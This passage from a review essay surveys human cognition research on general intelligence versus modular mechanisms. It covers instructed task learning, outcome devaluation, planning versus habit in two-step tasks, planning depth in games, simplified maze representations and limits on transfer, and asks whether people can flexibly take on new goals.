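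Kovacs and Conway also argue more directly against a general ability. Brain damage can impair performance on verbal tests but not spatial ones, or the reverse, which they think would be impossible if people used the same ability for both. This rules out a general ability that works alone, but not one that works alongside separate verbal and spatial abilities, since damage to either of those would produce the same pattern.

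Their other evidence includes the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. Scores on Raven's matrices rose by as much as 15 points in a generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic gained only two or three points in half a century. If a general ability had improved this much, vocabulary and arithmetic scores should have risen more. But schooling and familiarity with puzzles could affect one kind of test more than another, so this argument is weaker than the one from brain damage.

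Neither theory has fully identified its mechanism. Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the original theory treated the executive system "as a black box" without specifying its processes. For the other theory, Troche (2021) observes that nobody has found a single process that fully explains the positive correlations.

Modularists reply that separate mechanisms can share parts. Rabaglia and Marcus (2010), in *Neural reuse and human individual differences*, connect this with evidence that the brain uses the same tissue for different tasks, and suggest that this reuse may contribute to the positive correlations between people's scores on different tasks. The multiple-demand network could be one of the shared parts. Its activity in so many tasks would then explain the correlations, even if it is not the mechanism that solves the problems.

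Natural selection could have favoured a general ability as well as specialised ones, because dealing with the unfamiliar may itself have been a recurring problem. Geary (2025), in *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions*, argues that fluid intelligence and the frontoparietal network evolved because they helped people cope with change and novelty, mainly in competition with one another. Human ancestors' brains tripled in size over four million years, while those of other primates in the same regions did not, so a changing climate is unlikely to be the main cause. But the growth in overall brain size could equally have come from many specialised regions growing together.

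Geary suggests that *g* may only summarise differences at several levels, from the connections between nerve cells to the condition of whole networks, so he does not treat it as a mechanism either. Two people could then have the same *g* score for different reasons, one because of efficient nerve cells and the other because of a well-connected frontoparietal network.

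## Whether people can take on arbitrary new goals

Correlations between test scores describe how people differ, so they are of limited use for finding out what one person does when the task changes. Experimenters can study that directly, without having to ask how the thinking felt. They give someone a task that nobody has done before, or make a reward worthless halfway through, and record what the person does next.

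### Following new instructions

Almost every psychology experiment begins with an instruction, and participants usually carry it out straight away. In *Rapid instructed task learning*, Cole, Laurent and Stocco (2012) note that macaque monkeys need weeks or months to learn to respond when two pictures in a row match, while people can do it as soon as somebody explains the task.

Cole, Etzel and colleagues (2011), in *Rapid transfer of abstract rules to novel contexts*, tested this ability with 64 deliberately odd tasks. Each task combined three rules, with four options for each rule (4 × 4 × 4). The first rule was a question about each of the things that two words name, such as whether it is sweet. The second was how to combine the two answers, for example by checking whether they were the same. The third was which finger to press with if the result was yes. Someone who saw "sweet, same, left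 index" and then "grape" and "apple" had to press with the left index finger, because both are sweet. If only one had been sweet, the correct response would have been to press with the left middle finger.

Participants practised four of the tasks for two hours. Each of the 12 rules appeared in exactly one of these four tasks, so participants had practised every rule, but each in only one combination. They then did the four practised tasks and the 60 new ones in a brain scanner. They were right 93% of the time on the practised tasks and 92% on the new ones.

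The 92% is an average over three trials of each new task, so it doesn't show how accurate people were on the first. A separate group of 28 people, who had less time to prepare and respond, were right on 58% of first trials when the task's rules were also new to them, and on 71% when the task was a new combination of rules they had practised. Guessing between the two possible fingers would give 50%. So people can often carry out a new task at the first attempt, and they do it much better if they already know its parts.

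Cole and colleagues also trained a computer program to recognise which of the four combining rules a person was using, based on activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. After learning only from the practised tasks, the program picked the right rule on the new tasks 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is a small effect in 14 people, though chance alone would rarely produce it. It suggests that the brain uses partly the same pattern of activity for the rule "same" whether the question is about sweetness or loudness. *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials* reports that patterns of activity in the prefrontal cortex already differ between newly instructed rules in the first trials after the instruction.

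Recent work with monkeys shows in more detail how a brain might build tasks from shared parts. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys on three tasks. In the first, the monkeys judged the shape of a picture and answered by looking towards one of two opposite corners of the screen. In the second, they judged its colour and used the other two corners. In the third, they judged colour but used the first pair of corners. The prefrontal cortex represented colour with partly the same activity in both colour tasks, although the eye movements differed. During the third task, this shared colour activity came first and predicted the activity representing eye movements, which was also shared with the shape task.

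These monkeys, however, received no instructions. They already knew all three tasks and had to work out from rewards which one applied. In the shape task, their accuracy was only 47% on the fifteenth trial after a switch and did not reach 71% until the seventy-fifth. The experiment therefore shows how a brain can reuse parts, but not how a person can assemble them by following an instruction.

When people combine familiar tasks in a new way, they can also activate other tasks they have previously paired with them, even if the new combination does not require those tasks. Lee, Hazeltine and Jiang (2026), in *Neural traces of composite tasks in complex task representation*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 40 participants. The participants first learned simple tasks, such as checking a picture for one feature, and then paired tasks, in which they checked whether exactly one of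 two features was present. After practising simple task A with B and B with C, they sped up on A with C by about 3.1 milliseconds per trial, compared with 2.1 for pairs that had no such link. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and accuracy did not differ reliably. But while participants did A with C, their brain activity also carried traces of B, which the task did not require.

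Experiments like these are evidence against the view that every reasoning mechanism in the mind is restricted to one subject that mattered to our ancestors. Natural selection cannot have prepared anyone to press with the left index finger when exactly one of two things is loud. The mind must therefore have some way to connect loudness, a logical relation and a finger, though several mechanisms may do this together.

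Following new instructions is weaker evidence for planning, because the instruction supplies the procedure. A cook who follows a new recipe has accepted a new task, but whoever wrote the recipe did the planning. The cook would have to plan if told only that thirteen people were coming to dinner. Carrying out an instruction is also a separate ability from understanding it. Cole, Laurent and Stocco describe patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex who seemed to understand and remember their instructions but could not carry them out.

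### When a reward loses its value

A different kind of experiment keeps the task the same and changes what the person or animal wants. In one such procedure, called outcome devaluation, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then lets it eat pellets until it is full, or makes it feel sick after eating them, and returns it to the lever. The lever delivers nothing during the test, so the rat cannot learn anything new from it. A rat that presses because it wants the food should now press less. Rats do press less after moderate training, but after very long training they keep pressing, and psychologists then call the behaviour a habit.

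Researchers expected long training to produce habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to show this, all of which failed. In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist. Some had six training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Someone acting out of habit would keep pressing the pedal for that wrist, but extra training did not make people more likely to do so.

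Only one earlier study, by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had produced habits in people by training them for longer, and three later studies failed to repeat its result. Two of those three also found that many participants kept working for a snack after eating their fill of it, even with just one day's training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later, rather than having formed a habit so quickly. They therefore replaced food with money, so that one of the outcomes people had been earning now cost them money. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habit than one day, and most participants adjusted to the new values. Those who did not adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the change. In the older data, too, behaviour looked more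 like habit where devaluation had worked less well.

People do form habits in some conditions. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a game on people's own phones made them less sensitive to a drop in an outcome's value. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people practised a set of responses for up to 20 days and then learned that some of the correct responses had changed. They reverted to the old responses when they had very little time to prepare, but gave the new ones when they had more time.

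People generally stop pursuing a reward they no longer want, provided they understand the change and have a moment to think. This is good evidence that their current goals control what they do. But devaluation tests only whether people can drop a goal, and leaving a pedal alone requires no plan. A test of retargeting should therefore give them a new goal to pursue.

### Planners and habits in a two-step choice

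Suppose a player must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a red room 70% of the time and a blue room 30% of the time, and the right door does the reverse. The red room pays £1 and the blue room pays nothing. A planner multiplies each payoff by its probability, finds that the left door is worth 70p on average and the right door 30p, and goes left. A habit learner also ends up going left, but it keeps only a running score for each door, based on what that door has paid. Say the scores are 70 and 30.

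Somebody now announces that the rooms have swapped payoffs. The planner repeats the multiplication, gets 30p for the left door and 70p for the right, and chooses the right door on the next turn. The habit learner stores nothing about rooms, so the announcement has no effect on it and it goes left again. If it wins nothing, it lowers the left door's score by, say, a tenth, from 70 to 63. At that rate, it would take at least nine losses for the score to fall below 30.

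*Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a very similar experiment by Jan Gläscher and colleagues. They taught people where each first choice tended to lead, and only afterwards told them what the later outcomes were worth. People immediately chose as a planner would. This is some of the clearest evidence for redirection, because the experimenters changed what was worth reaching while people's knowledge of the routes stayed the same. But planning's advantage faded as people gained experience of the payoffs, and habit learning soon had more influence on their choices.

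In the best-known version of the task, nobody tells people when the rewards change. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people make about 200 pairs of choices while the chances of winning slowly drifted. The informative trials were those in which a person's first choice led to the less likely place and the person then won. In the doors example, this means going left, unexpectedly landing in the blue room and winning there. A habit learner is then more likely to go left again, because going left led to a win. A planner is more likely to go right, because the right door leads to the blue room more often.

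People used both planning and habit, with typical weights of 39% and 61% in the mixture that best fitted their choices, and ten of the 17 individually showed the planner's pattern. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward, also reflected both influences, in proportions that matched people's choices. Daw and colleagues had expected the two to be separate in the brain, with this activity reflecting only habit learning.

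The 39% depends on how the task is designed and explained. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little extra reward for planning. Instructions also make a large difference. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, 21 people did a related task without learning which feature of their first choice affected what came next. They showed no sign of planning as a group, and only nine showed any individually. By contrast, *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making* describes an earlier study in which a story about magic carpets explained every part of the task, and people planned most of the time. Some of what looked like habit in the original experiment may therefore have been planning based on a misunderstanding of the task.

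### Reusing an old plan for a new goal

Even when people respond to a new goal, they may not search for a new plan. In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people to collect and sell gems. Each of four cities held fixed numbers of triangular, square and circular gems, and each trial began with a new list of prices, some of them negative, which set the goal. During training, two of the cities were always the best choices. The test trials included new price lists for which the other two cities were best.

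On one test list, triangular gems sold for $2 and every other gem cost the player $1. A city that had been good in training held 120 triangles, 50 squares and 110 circles, so it was worth 240 − 50 − 110 = $80. A city that had been poor in training held 140 triangles, 150 squares and 40 circles, so it was worth 280 − 150 − 40 = $90. A planner who knew what every city held would have switched.

On 69% of test trials, people went to one of the two cities that had been best in training, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. On 93% of those trials, they chose whichever of the two suited the new prices. They seem to have remembered these two cities, calculated what each was worth under the new goal, and ignored the others.

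This may have been sensible, since someone who always chose the better old city would have averaged $165 across the four test lists, compared with $180 for perfect choices. Participants had also visited each of the other two cities on only about 6% of training trials, so they may not have remembered well what those cities held. The experiment shows a middle way between searching and retrieving, in which people evaluate a few stored plans against their current goal. That fits Wentworth's concession that people mostly act on stored answers. It still counts as a kind of retargeting, but it would fail whenever none of the stored plans was any good.

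### How far ahead people look

Board games are a better test of search, because a player soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. In one such game, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* puts the number of unfinished positions at about 12 million billion, which is too many for any player to store a move for each.

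Bas van Opheusden and colleagues used this game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). They wrote a program that scores a position by the patterns in it, such as three pieces in a row with a free space beside them. The program looks ahead from the most promising moves, drops the poor ones and sometimes misses a pattern. The researchers adjusted its settings to match each person's moves as closely as possible, then used those settings to estimate how many moves ahead the person looked. More skilled players looked further ahead and missed fewer patterns.

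Nobody observes a player's search directly, so the estimate is only as accurate as the program. A player who is very good at recognizing patterns might choose the same moves without looking ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that the program also predicted how long people took and where they looked. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes another check, which is to train neural networks on a very large number of human moves to estimate how predictable those moves are. If the networks predict moves much better than the planning program does, the program is missing something about how people play.

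People also adjust how far ahead they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants had to find routes that collected gems, in problems that required looking one to eight steps ahead. The researchers compared each person's first plan, up to the point where the person turned back, with the plans of programs that looked one to eight steps ahead. For every group of problems, the best match was the program that looked exactly as far ahead as the problems required. This is what one would expect if people can extend or shorten their search, but not if they follow a fixed routine. The depth of the search would then be rather like the limit of *n* beliefs in Carruthers's planning module, if the module could change *n*.

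People seem to search much less deeply in an unfamiliar game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares two models of how people think about games that are new to them. One is an expert model based on van Opheusden's work, which looks about five moves ahead, as people did after hours of play. The other judges positions more simply and searches less deeply. This quicker, shallower model describes newcomers better. So people can begin to plan in a new game almost at once, but they seem to plan more deeply only with experience.

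Searching is only part of planning, since a planner must also decide what to think about. Mark Ho and colleagues studied this with mazes in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021). Participants could see the whole maze from the start. The goal, the starting point and most of the obstacles changed on every trial. Ho and colleagues proposed that people plan with a simplified version of the maze, chosen to maximise

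value = U − C

where U measures how well the resulting plan works in the real maze, and C is the cost of keeping the simplified version in mind, which rises with the number of obstacles in it. Suppose that a maze has seven obstacles, that each costs one point to keep in mind, and that each step of the route also costs one point. With all seven in mind, a person finds a route of 16 steps, so the value is −16 − 7 = −23. If only two obstacles affect the route, keeping just those two in mind gives the same 16 steps and a value of −18. With none in mind, the person walks into a dead end and needs 22 steps, for a value of −22. The version with two obstacles is best.

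Ho and colleagues tested the proposal partly by asking people about the obstacles afterwards. In one test, they showed people two obstacles and asked which had been in the maze and how sure they were. People had better memory for the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include in their simplified version of the maze than for those it predicted they would leave out, although all of them had been in plain view. The researchers also asked how aware people had been of each obstacle, a measure that relies on introspection, unlike the memory test.

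These results matter for retargeting because the goal determines which obstacles are worth keeping in mind. If the goal moves to another corner, a wall that was irrelevant may now block the way. People apparently rebuild their picture of the problem for each new goal. The mazes make this easy, however, because everything that could matter is already on the screen.

### What people fail to carry over

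When the relevant information is in memory instead, people often fail to use it. In the early 1980s Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a problem about a patient with a tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue it passed through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about 10% of students thought of this unaided.

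Other students first read a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force, so he sent small groups along many roads at the same time. Only about 30% of these students then solved the tumour problem. When the experimenters told them that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%.

The hint added nothing about rays or tumours. Most of the students who needed it could apply the general's plan to the new goal, but had not thought of doing so. This counts against a general planner that automatically finds whatever the person knows that would help, though not against a general planner as such. It is also consistent with Fodor's claim that central systems are open in principle, since the hint shows that the information was available. But in practice, a new goal redirects people's planning only as far as they recall the right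 material.

If one mechanism did all the planning and practice improved it, practice at one kind of problem should help with others. In *Putting brain training to the test* (2010), Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on more than 11,000 people who trained online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning tasks and got better at them, but the improvement did not carry over to other tests, even closely related ones. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reached a similar conclusion about working memory training in a 2016 review of 87 publications. Training helped people with similar memory tasks, but when the reviewers compared trainees with people who had done some other activity, they found no convincing evidence that training improved reasoning.

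Training would fail in this way if the mind had many separate planners, but also if it had one planner that practice cannot improve and people who train simply learned tricks that suit each game. The failure therefore rules out only a general planner that gets stronger with practice.

Expertise is similarly narrow. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds. A master could put back about 16 pieces and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner. The master's advantage lay mainly in knowing patterns that occur in real games. Looking ahead seems to depend on such patterns too, since the four-in-a-row players who looked furthest ahead also overlooked the fewest patterns. A person who can plan many moves ahead in one game may manage only one or two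 in another.

### How new the goals are

Together, these experiments show more than Benito's list of jobs did. Experimenters chose the goals, changed them while participants' knowledge stayed much the same, and scored the results. Participants adjusted, often on the next trial. In the board game and the mazes, they also seem to have compared possible moves rather than retrieved an answer.

Whether one mechanism is responsible is much less clear. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* provides a little evidence that it is. In one of its experiments, people whose choices in a two-step task looked more like planning were also more sensitive when one colour of coin lost its value. But both measures came from the same game, so anyone who understood the game better would have done well on both. The imaging results on instructed tasks don't settle the question either. The lateral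 prefrontal cortex overlaps with the multiple-demand network and reuses rules in many tasks. That reuse is consistent with a single planner, but equally with several planners that share a stock of rules.

The goals in these experiments were small and lasted for seconds or minutes. People adopted them because an experimenter asked them to, usually in return for money or course credit. Adopting such a goal is therefore more like the LessWrong commenter's ten minutes of mathematics than like a change in what somebody ultimately wants.

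The experiments on changed payoffs also barely test goal-neutrality, because they mostly exchange one amount of money or points for another. Cosmides and Tooby's view suggests that people plan better for goals that resemble ancestral ones. To test this, researchers could give everyone the same maze and payment, but tell some people that the target is a friend in trouble and others that it is a block of iron. If the first group found shorter routes, the planner might not be goal-neutral, although that group might also just have tried harder.

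One way round the problem of effort is to have experienced four-in-a-row players play a version in which the first to get four in a row loses. They would know the same patterns and be just as keen to win, but patterns that used to be good would now be bad. If they soon looked as far ahead as in the ordinary game, their ability to search would appear to be separate from the goal it usually serves. If they had to relearn how to look that far ahead, this seemingly general ability would be largely specific to the goal they had practised.
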